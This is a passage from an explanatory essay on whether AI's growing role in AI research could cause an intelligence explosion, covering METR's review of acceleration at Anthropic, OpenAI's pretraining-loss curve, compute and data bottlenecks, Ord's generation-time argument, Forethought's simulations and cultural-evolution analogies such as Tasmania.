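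Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed this information because it could speed up other developers. Halfway through the review, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Readers therefore have to take much of METR's judgement on trust. Even the unredacted evidence wasn't decisive, since METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) also mentions disagreements within METR's team.

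There is still some reason to trust the judgement. Mowshowitz notes that people at METR had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times the old pace for the year. The result was also unfavourable to Anthropic, as METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judges that the company's public August report had understated the acceleration.

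Anthropic's researchers found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of compute or data, that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of model training, so people were still doing essential parts of the research when the pace doubled. The researchers described early signs that AI might soon make such contributions.

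### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour

Doubling overall progress requires a much larger gain in what researchers get done. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that gain by working backwards from METR's figure. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Suppose better algorithms and more training compute each normally supply half of the progress in AI. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. If algorithms normally supply two-thirds, they have to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for doubt about the size and cause of the acceleration.

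If labour and compute for experiments matter equally in the search for better algorithms, and multiply each other's effect, the speed of research is proportional to

$\sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment compute}}$

With no extra compute, doubling the speed therefore takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain in labour has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months at that pace, the gain needed is about tenfold. This is as if each researcher had ten working days for every day that passed. Hiring ten times as many people would not have the same effect, because they would get in one another's way.

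Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelvefold, which agrees well with this estimate, but the agreement is weak evidence because such reports have been so wrong. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that labour and compute matter equally. If algorithms improve two and a half times as fast, the required gain is about sixfold at equal weights, but less than fourfold if labour has 70 per cent of the weight and 21-fold if it has 30 per cent.

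### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which is called pretraining. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argued that most AI methods use the intelligence that comes from learning to predict, and that developers should use pretraining loss to set shared safety standards.

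*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. By these fits, it fell more in the nine months after February than in the three years before. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from the compute and data used in training, would suggest a slowdown.

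People could have caused this break without much help from AI. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), another LessWrong post, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could have fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research and then used compute it had previously been unable to use. This explanation fits the timing, and anyone who argues that AI caused the break has to show why this explanation is insufficient.

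The measurement itself has problems. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and a separate concern that the figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into pieces. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is unlikely, though OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. The curve also shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

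Loss barely moved over those years because most of the progress came after pretraining, from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, includes Anthropic's loss curve and lists as a limitation that the measure omits reinforcement learning.

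Wider measures of capability also show no clear counterpart to the faster fall in loss. In METR's update of 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues found that AI was improving rapidly on tasks relevant to AI research, and that this improvement was becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the original time horizon had doubled every four months, and the update showed some abilities still improving exponentially, which implies a steady growth rate.

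Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that on 5 December METR proposed a possible reason why OpenAI's pretraining loss departs from its trend while the ECI and a second index, the MCI, do not. METR's idea is that models differ in how much they gain from longer answers, which affects their benchmark results but not their pretraining loss. METR presented this as a hypothesis that it had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

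### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

The most developed sceptical argument, Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), predates all this evidence from November. Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects extremely rapid progress, but estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, and stronger still to run away.

Companies have needed exponentially growing resources to keep AI improving at its usual pace, because each advance makes the next one harder. Part of AI's contribution to research, perhaps all of it, therefore only prevents a slowdown. A company could report real and growing productivity gains from AI every year without its models improving any faster.

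Naam adds that impressive AI results translate into smaller gains in actual research progress. The OpenAI and Google data used in Naam's earlier comparison of time horizons suggested that real research is harder than benchmarks. Even a fourfold gain in labour would only double research speed if labour and compute mattered equally. Cunningham and colleagues' spending-based calculation gives a shortfall of the same size if running AI researchers uses a tenth of a laboratory's research budget.

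Naam also wrote in September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. But the forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that the faster pace is visible only in data that include the companies' unreleased models, and that the companies run their own models with far more compute than outsiders can.

METR's findings make it hard to maintain Naam's claim that AI has only kept progress from slowing, at least at Anthropic and on well-specified tasks. They don't show that the gains extend to the less tidy parts of research, where the models did poorly in METR's own tests in November. Cotra's arithmetic supports Naam in one respect, because a tenfold gain in labour only doubles the pace of progress, which is a sharply diminishing return.

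Naam's estimate describes 2026 better than it predicts later years. It measures how strong the feedback is now, but the feedback could become several times stronger once AI can do the work that still needs people. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that the question needs better data.

### A faster pace and a self-sustaining one

A large gain in research labour can speed up progress for a time without starting a self-sustaining process. Suppose AI makes researchers ten times as productive and then stops getting more helpful. If labour and compute matter equally, total research effort rises by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. With returns to research of 1, algorithmic efficiency is eventually about 3.2 times as high as it would have been otherwise. Efficiency has been tripling each year, so this gain equals about one extra year of progress.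 Progress then slows to its old rate as ideas get harder to find.

The extra progress METR found at Anthropic is roughly this size, about one year's worth, so a single large productivity gain could account for much of it. For progress to sustain itself, each new model would have to produce a further gain that is large enough.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, likewise takes the report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research completely, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. Better models have added more to research labour than Davidson expected. That labour has also sped up progress without faster growth in compute, which is evidence against compute strictly limiting progress, though compute could still become the limit later. Davidson thinks full automation would make progress two to three times faster even if it did not keep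 accelerating afterwards.

A rough calculation also suggests the feedback was still too weak. AECI had been rising about 29 points a year on METR's new trend. If researchers' productivity rose tenfold over those 29 points, each point raised it by about 8 per cent. That is close to the 9 per cent Cunningham and colleagues estimated and well below their 15 per cent threshold. The tenfold figure is uncertain, and the effect could be stronger than average in the latest models.

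The evidence up to December 2026 shows that progress sped up substantially at one company, probably mostly because of AI, while people, compute and other inputs were still contributing. It does not show that the feedback is strong enough to continue without them. METR's main estimate compares the average pace before October 2025 with the average pace afterwards, so it can't show whether progress was still accelerating at the end of the year or had settled at the higher rate.

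## Limits inside the data centre: experiments, data and the length of each cycle

Suppose AI could do all the thinking in AI research, but a company had only the chips it already owned. If research needed only thinking, progress would accelerate whenever the returns to research, $r$, were above 1. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas, data to train models on and time for each training run to finish. They may also eventually run out of better algorithms to find.

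### Whether more thinking can replace experiments

Economists call two inputs complements if more of one is little use without more of the other, as with taxis and taxi drivers, and substitutes if one can take the other's place, as with gas and electric heating. In AI research the inputs are compute for experiments and the labour of researchers, human or artificial. More labour might make up for scarce compute if researchers chose experiments more carefully, ran them on smaller models and stopped the unpromising ones early. But if nobody can tell whether an idea works without an experiment that uses a lot of compute, extra researchers will add little because they will have to wait for the same chips.

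The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. If compute $K$ and labour $L$ have equal weight, research effort is

$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \quad \rho = (\sigma - 1)/\sigma$

When $\sigma$ is exactly 1, this becomes $\sqrt{KL}$, the formula behind Cotra's estimate of a tenfold gain in labour at Anthropic. With compute fixed, the effect of extra labour depends heavily on $\sigma$:

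| Increase in labour | Effort at $\sigma$ = 0.5 | At $\sigma$ = 0.83 | At $\sigma$ = 1 | At $\sigma$ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100-fold | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10 | 35 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0 | 10 | 32 | 330 |
| 100,000-fold | 2.0 | 20 | 316 | 32,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | no limit | no limit |

Below 1, research effort has a ceiling that no amount of labour can lift.

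*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate $\sigma$ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. The method compares research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of compute. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company will use about three times as much of it per employee if $\sigma$ is 0.5, ten times as much if $\sigma$ is 1, and about 380 times as much if $\sigma$ is 2.58.

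They fitted two models and got opposite answers. The first counts raw compute and gives a $\sigma$ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. The second counts near-frontier experiments, which are training runs close in size to the company's largest. These become more expensive as models grow, so a company can buy far more compute every year without being able to run more of them. This model gives a $\sigma$ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A $\sigma$ of 0 would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

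In the first case, the condition for an explosion is the usual one, that $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. In the second, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. A fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If $\sigma$ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, only half of $\lambda$ counts, so an $r$ of 1.5 falls to 0.75.

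Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so the second model can hardly show what happens when that number changes. The first model has better data, but adding the size of the training runs to the equation changed its answer, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure. Ho and Whitfill argue in *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the whole debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

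Researchers' guesses suggest that compute matters less than the second model implies. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) cites interviews for the forecast AI 2027, in which AI researchers thought that having only a tenth of their compute would slow their progress by 40 per cent. Under strict complementarity, it would slow by 90 per cent. But a guess about the effect of losing compute is weak evidence about the effect of a thousandfold increase in labour.

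### How much speed a fixed stock of chips allows

Estimates of $\sigma$ for workers and machinery in other industries are mostly below 1. Epoch AI cited a figure of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which would limit the speed-up of AI research to a factor of five or six. Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) reports that the economic estimates imply limits between 2 and 100 times the current pace, and gives several reasons to expect a higher limit in AI research.

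The estimates usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to machinery varied only about twofold, so applying them to a thousandfold increase means extrapolating far beyond the data. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because firms gradually reorganise to make better use of whatever is abundant. AI researchers might reorganise in days or weeks.

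Davidson also argues that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Sceptics can reply that only near-frontier experiments matter, and that a fixed stock of chips always allows the same number of those. But over the past decade the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen. If those experiments were a strict bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it didn't. This is good evidence against a strict bottleneck, though a partial one is still possible.

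Davidson's best guess is that $\sigma$ lies between about 0.83 and 1, which puts the limit at 30 times the current pace or higher. As the table shows, a $\sigma$ of 0.83 makes little difference when labour rises tenfold but removes two-thirds of the benefit of a thousandfold rise. In 2025 Davidson estimated a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software gains made within a single year, without new chips, would be worth a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

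Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, expects much less. InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026) reports that he disputed a simple argument for runaway growth on the No Priors podcast: automating half of AI research doubles the pace of progress, automating 90 per cent multiplies it by ten, and automating 99 per cent multiplies it by a hundred. This would be correct if human labour were the only thing in short supply. But in 2024, when McGrew was running OpenAI's research, the limits were the number, location and networking of chips, not the number of engineers.

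McGrew estimates that laboratories now use their chips about 35 per cent as effectively as possible when looking for new discoveries. Fully automated research might raise this to 90 per cent, about 2.6 times the current level, which McGrew compares to the step from GPT-4o to reasoning models such as o3. Going from 90 to 99 per cent would add only another tenth. Progress would follow an S-curve and level off until laboratories had more chips.

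"Best possible" is ambiguous. If it means the best use of chips with today's algorithms, each better algorithm raises the maximum, because experiments then need less compute. If it includes every algorithm anyone could ever invent, it is hard to see how McGrew could know that laboratories have reached 35 per cent. Cotra's estimate of a two- to threefold speed-up in Anthropic's algorithms is close to the whole gain McGrew expects, even though AI had not yet taken over the research. This does not refute McGrew, because Anthropic was still acquiring chips.

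### Algorithms that work only at large scale

Experiments that use less compute help only if small tests predict what will happen in large models. In Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Davidson discuss breakthroughs that help only at large scale, such as the transformer and mixture of experts (a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text). An automated researcher with little compute might test such an idea, see no benefit and drop it. If the supply of chips never grows, a company also never reaches the larger scales at which further ideas of this kind would start to help.

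The size of this effect is uncertain. Epoch AI found that the efficiency of image recognition doubled every nine months, while OpenAI found a doubling time of 16 months when it held performance fixed. One explanation is that some of the faster progress came from methods that help only larger systems. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson suggests that algorithms might improve only half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve $r$, and Davidson accepts that it could very plausibly prevent an explosion. The earlier estimate of 1.2 for $r$ already includes a deduction of nearly half for this reason, so halving it again would count the effect twice.

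This seems the most serious limit on experiments because it affects whether progress accelerates, not just its maximum speed. It is also hard to study from outside because AI companies own the records of which ideas worked at which scale.

### Running out of data

An AI system that learns much less efficiently than a person needs far more examples, and most work leaves few usable records. Games are an exception because a program can generate its own examples by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did to master chess in four hours. Companies cannot carry out millions of mergers that quickly to produce training examples. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, suggests that AI will probably need new methods to learn efficiently from little data.

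Davidson expects automated researchers to find such methods. Learning algorithms transfer well to new tasks, even though the networks they train often don't. For example, an algorithm that trains a network to play chess can also train one to play Go, although the chess network itself would be no good at Go. Developers created the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and the control of AI agents. If automated researchers discovered an algorithm that learned as efficiently as people do, other AI systems could use it to learn most jobs from about as much experience as a person needs. Davidson thinks companies could gather that much data within months.

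That answer assumes that the explosion in AI research has already happened, but a shortage of data might prevent it. Davidson grants that a shortage could delay the full automation of AI research. There is plenty of data on coding, for example, but very little that shows good research taste. Once AI can do all the research, having too little data seems less of a problem, because researchers can use the same data in many experiments and better algorithms need less data to reach the same capability.

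Data quality is a harder problem. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study of public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. If much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data, forecasts that extend the trend depend on data continuing to improve.

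Companies have improved their data partly by extracting knowledge that people already have. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from. But an AI that was better than the best human experts would have no one left to copy. Patel is less worried, because the main improvements in the study came from better filtering and from synthetic data, which is text that AI systems generate for training. Machine-learning researchers can do this work without expertise in other fields, so AI systems doing research probably could too. Filtering can't produce better examples than the data contains, but an AI could make better ones by thinking for much longer than usual about each problem. It could also set itself problems that are hard to solve but easy to check.

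New research methods would also arrive without teaching material. Current models learned about the transformer from millions of posts, tutorials and programs, as well as the paper that introduced it. If AIs doing research invented a replacement, they would have only their own write-ups to learn from, and might understand it less well than human researchers understand the transformer. Their own discovery could therefore leave them below the human level at research. Davidson calls this a "paradigm tax". AIs could overcome it by generating many examples, or by getting better at learning from a few.

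Davidson's general reply is that these handicaps slow every step by about the same proportion, so the steps still get shorter. In the earlier example, successive doublings took 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and any number of them fitted within eight months. If each took 50 per cent longer, they would take 3, 2.25 and about 1.7 months, and any number would fit within a year.

The reply fails if the handicap grows. If it multiplied the length of the first doubling by 1.5, the second by 1.5² and the third by 1.5³, the doublings would take 3, 3.4 and 3.8 months, and progress would slow down. Davidson's reason to expect a constant handicap is that every new method arrives equally short of teaching material. But checking examples may also get steadily harder as they move further beyond what people can produce, and nobody has measured whether it does.

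### Why the length of each cycle matters

A better algorithm speeds up research only after someone has tested it, trained a model with it and put the model to work. The growth equations in the earlier sections leave out this delay because they treat improvement as continuous. Ord compares the process to the howl of feedback between a microphone and its loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Ord calls the length of a step the generation time, and in AI research it can be months.

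A fixed generation time rules out a finite-time singularity, however large the gains are. Take the equation $dA/dt = A^2$, with $A$ starting at 1 and time measured in years. If improvement is continuous, $A$ reaches infinity after exactly one year. Now suppose the gains arrive only once a year, so that

$A_{n+1} = A_n + A_n^2$

Then $A$ is 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three, 1,806 after four and more than three million after five. This is much faster than exponential growth. But only a finite number of steps fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so $A$ is finite on every date. This also holds if the generation time varies but never falls below some positive minimum.

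To reach infinity by a fixed date, the process has to complete infinitely many cycles before then. Let $T_n$ be the length of the $n$th cycle and $\Delta A_n$ the gain it brings. Ord proves that there is a finite-time singularity if and only if

$\sum T_n$ is finite and $\sum \Delta A_n$ is infinite.

Both conditions are necessary. Suppose the cycles last 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year and so on. These lengths shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if each cycle multiplies $A$ by $2^A$. If the $n$th cycle instead lasts $1/n^{1.01}$ years, which is almost the same at first, the total is about 100.6 years. By then $A$ will have passed every finite value, even if the successive gains in $A$ are only 1, ½, ⅓ and so on.

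Ord illustrates the theorem with a model that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, eleven years before Yudkowsky used the same series. Suppose AI researchers do all the work needed to double the speed of computers, and they run on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, the outcome is quite different:

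| Doubling | Computing speed | Year completed, no minimum | Year completed, three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3rd | 8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4th | 16 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 5th | 32 | 3.875 | 4 |
| 10th | 1,024 | 3.996 | 5.25 |
| 20th | 1,048,576 | two minutes before year 4 | 7.75 |

With the minimum, growth settles at four doublings a year, a sixteenfold annual increase. This is exponential growth, so there is no singularity in year 4 or any other year, but it still produces a millionfold gain in under eight years.

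Each cycle of improvement seems very likely to have some minimum length. Replacing the machines that print the finest chips could take decades, and improving pretraining takes months, but an AI can redesign its scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and work in steps, within seconds. Ord expects such fast cycles to run out of gains quickly, because each improves only a small part of the system.

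Developers can shorten training by using some of their efficiency gains to finish sooner instead of building a more capable model. Davidson and Tom Houlden tested for Forethought how much this would slow the acceleration of progress. Software might normally have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled, and they estimated that shorter training runs would require a sixth doubling. This hardly changed the results of their simulations. However, they did not include a minimum training time, so their finding applies only while training runs can still be shortened.

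If cycles have a minimum length, Ord thinks an explosion would probably pass through four phases. It begins with exponential growth at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, each cycle gets shorter and growth becomes super-exponential. Once the cycles can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, growth slows as the system approaches some ceiling.

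A model whose capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third would be improving super-exponentially, but those figures would not imply a singularity. Ord adds that an elasticity above 1 over some range is only limited evidence of an explosion, because the outcome depends on the whole curve. The time AI takes to double in capability can't replace generation time as a measure either, because it can shrink towards zero through larger and larger gains per cycle alone. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

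### Ceilings on software

People often discuss an intelligence explosion as if it would end only at perfect rationality. Ord lists several ceilings, some of them much lower:

- Even perfect reasoning has limits.
- A given amount of matter and energy can support only so much intelligence. The solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expansion beyond it would be slow.
- The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer.
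- The best possible neural network may likewise make much poorer use of compute than some other kind of system.
- Training data may lack information about some skills, especially skills that are hard to put into words.
- Progress might stop earlier still because of some weakness in the AI that started it.

If the stock of chips is fixed, the limits on algorithms and data matter first. Forethought estimates that the first AI able to automate AI research completely would be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away from the limits of software, so better software could eventually make training between a million and ten quadrillion times as efficient.

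For the first part of this estimate, Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first such AI takes about $10^{28}$ arithmetic operations, while a person's brain does the equivalent of about $10^{24}$ over a lifetime of learning. To allow for uncertainty, they say the AI's training would be 2 to 6 orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. For the second part, they guess that the best possible software could be 4 to 10 orders of magnitude more efficient than human learning. Unlike a person, an AI can spend all its training on relevant material, learn from better examples and share what it knows directly with its copies.

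The largest gain they propose comes from the brain's shortage of experience. Under a rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling, a language model should be trained on about 20 pieces of data for every adjustable number. The brain has perhaps $10^{14}$ connections but takes in only about $10^{9}$ pieces of data in 30 years, at one a second. If the rule applied to brains, a smaller brain with far more experience could reach the same ability with 4 to 5 orders of magnitude less computation. In Forethought's podcast, Tillman doubts this, because the ideal brain would then be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years. There is no good reason to think a rule for language models extends that far. The whole range is also far beyond any recorded gain, since Epoch AI found a gain of about two orders of magnitude in three years for GPT-2 and no examples of much larger gains over any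 period.

### Simulations of a bounded explosion

Davidson and Houlden used these limits to simulate what happens after AI takes over AI research. In their scenario, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher. Each system is as capable as the person it replaces and thinks 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. Compute stays fixed, nobody pauses for safety checks, and $\sigma$ is 1. They drew the uncertain quantities at random from these ranges:

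| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research ($r$) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Orders of magnitude to the limits of software | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Rise in the pace of progress for a 1% rise in parallel labour | 0.15% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

They also assumed that $r$ falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit. In the middle case, $r$ therefore drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, after slightly less than two orders of magnitude of improvement. Progress accelerates until then and slows afterwards, though it is already very fast when it starts to slow.

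In 57 per cent of the simulations, at least three years of AI progress at the recent rate happened within one year, and in 18 per cent at least ten years of progress did. Within four months, the figures were 41 and 12 per cent. Davidson and Houlden gave no percentage for 30 years of progress in one year, but wrote that it won't happen without a major change in how AI works. AI training has recently gained about one order of magnitude a year from compute and algorithms combined, so 30 years of progress would require 30 orders of magnitude, nearly twice their highest estimate of what is available.

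These results depend mostly on the guess about the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden assume that software and compute each supplied half of recent progress. With compute fixed, software must therefore advance at six times its old pace to produce three years of overall progress in one year, and at twenty times to produce ten. Under their assumptions, the initial speed-up has a 60 per cent chance of being at least sixfold and a 17 per cent chance of being at least twentyfold. These chances are almost the same as the simulated ones, so the feedback after the first jump seems to change the results very little.

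The guess rests on thin evidence. Five AI researchers' answers implied about a tenfold speed-up in software when they estimated the total, and 28-fold when they estimated each source of improvement separately. A simple economic calculation gave 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower central estimate of eightfold, partly because earlier AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements. Even that could be too high if $\sigma$ is well below 1. With a $\sigma$ of 0.7, no amount of labour would produce an eightfold speed-up.

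Even a jump that soon levels off could have enormous effects. Progress from GPT-2 to ChatGPT took about three years, and progress from ChatGPT to o3 took another three. By one estimate that Davidson and Houlden cite, six years of progress could turn 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, into 30 million superintelligent ones, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. Each one's lead over the best human expert would be about three times that expert's lead over a typical one. Ord points out that even a steady tenfold speed-up in research would bring many of the dangers of an explosion.

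## The accumulated knowledge an agent depends on

The automated researchers in these simulations start with everything human AI researchers know. No individual, however clever, could build general AI without that knowledge, because the mathematics, programming languages, chips and training methods took many people many generations to develop. This is another reason to compare a machine with the whole research community rather than with its cleverest member.

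*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes intelligence, an individual's mental capacity, from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems with tools and other aids. Human intelligence has changed little over recorded history, so a chipmaker differs from a Bronze Age smith almost entirely in techne.

### A genius born 20,000 years ago

A girl born 20,000 years ago with the mind of John von Neumann would meet nobody who could write, farm or smelt metal. She might invent a better fish trap or a way of counting large numbers, but she could not invent the computer, because she would first need numerals, algebra, glass, metalworking and electricity. She would also have to spend time finding food. Most of what she did discover would probably be forgotten within a few generations.

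If she had a modern library that she could read, but no tools, she would no longer have to discover that microbes cause disease or that some rocks contain copper, which might save her people thousands of years. But she couldn't learn from a chemistry book which rocks in her own valley contain copper. Even the crude transistor of 1947 needed very pure germanium, which requires furnaces, chemicals and a power supply. Each of those requires other tools, and she would die long before she had made them all.

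An AI in a modern data centre is much better off than she is in either case. It starts with the library and working computers, and people keep the power on.

### Explorers who starved where others lived well

Milder versions of the first case have happened. In 1860 Robert Burke set out with three other men to cross Australia from south to north, with five loaded camels, a horse and twelve weeks of food. Henrich and McElreath, in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, write that supplies ran short after about ten weeks and that one of the men, Gray, died after twelve. The Yandruwandha people gave the survivors cakes made from nardoo, a fern. The men later prepared nardoo themselves but left out steps that make it safe, and they wasted away while eating large amounts of it. Burke and Wills died. King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. Henrich also tells the story in *The Secret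 of Our Success* (2015).

Every man on Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition in the 1840s died. Some were stranded on King William Island. Henrich told Maclean's in *Humans’ capacity for culture is the key to our success* that the Inuit name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat". Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue in *The cultural niche* that people spread across the world mainly because they learn from one another, and that no individual is clever enough to work out alone how to live in each new place.

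Cleverness can do harm when it leads someone to discard inherited practice. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, which people remove by long soaking and toasting. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* notes that amounts of cyanide too small to taste can still cause serious illness over time. A clever cook who judged each step by its effect on taste might skip some steps and slowly poison the family.

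Outsiders can acquire such knowledge if they are willing to learn. Roald Amundsen, who reached the South Pole in 1911, credited his success to what Inuit had taught him during an earlier stay in the Arctic, according to *The Changing Landscape of Arctic Traditional Food* (Lougheed, 2010). But contact alone may not be enough. The Norse settlers of Greenland exchanged objects with Inuit, yet *Disequilibrium, Adaptation, and the Norse Settlement of Greenland* reports that they never took up the harpoon.

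### The collective brain and the case of Tasmania

Henrich calls a population a "collective brain" when its members learn from one another and so produce ideas that none of them could have had alone. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* describes this view, in which an innovation doesn't depend on a particular innovator, just as a thought doesn't depend on a particular neuron.

If knowledge depends on the size of the group that shares it, a shrinking group should lose some of it. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) applied this idea to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tool, while people across the strait had most of these and hundreds more. One site had one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, and one for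 every fifteen 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago.

In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse, but a few do better by luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. Average skill $\bar{z}$ changes in each generation by

$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta(0.577 + \ln N)$

where $N$ is the number of learners, $\alpha$ is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and $\beta$ measures how much the copies vary. For a fairly simple skill with $\alpha$ five times as large as $\beta$, a group needs about 83 learners to avoid losing ground. For a harder skill with $\alpha$ nine times as large as $\beta$, it needs about 4,550. A population that fell from 10,000 to 1,000 would keep improving at the simple skill and gradually lose the hard one.

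In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) reject both the model and the example. They argue that Tasmanians are known to have given up only one kind of artefact, bone points, which were easier to make than the baskets and seaworthy bark canoes they made later. In small societies, people also seem to learn mostly from their parents rather than from the best expert. Of eight studies that compared population size with other possible causes of complex technology, six found that population size had no effect.

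Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that the model still works if people learn mainly from their parents and only sometimes from experts, though skills then change more slowly. They add that the relevant population size is the number of people who share information, which a census doesn't measure, and that the theory depends little on Tasmania. Other evidence is mixed. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* found that, across 40 groups, larger populations had more kinds of tools for getting food. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports an experiment in which people designing paper planes made progress if they could copy from one other person, but not if they could copy from two or four. Seeing more designs may have overloaded people's memory.

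Tasmania is therefore weak evidence that a smaller population loses technology. But the dispute over Tasmania does not affect the objection to an intelligence threshold, which relies only on the more modest claim that individuals depend heavily on what others have already learned.

### Hidalgo's limit on what one person can know

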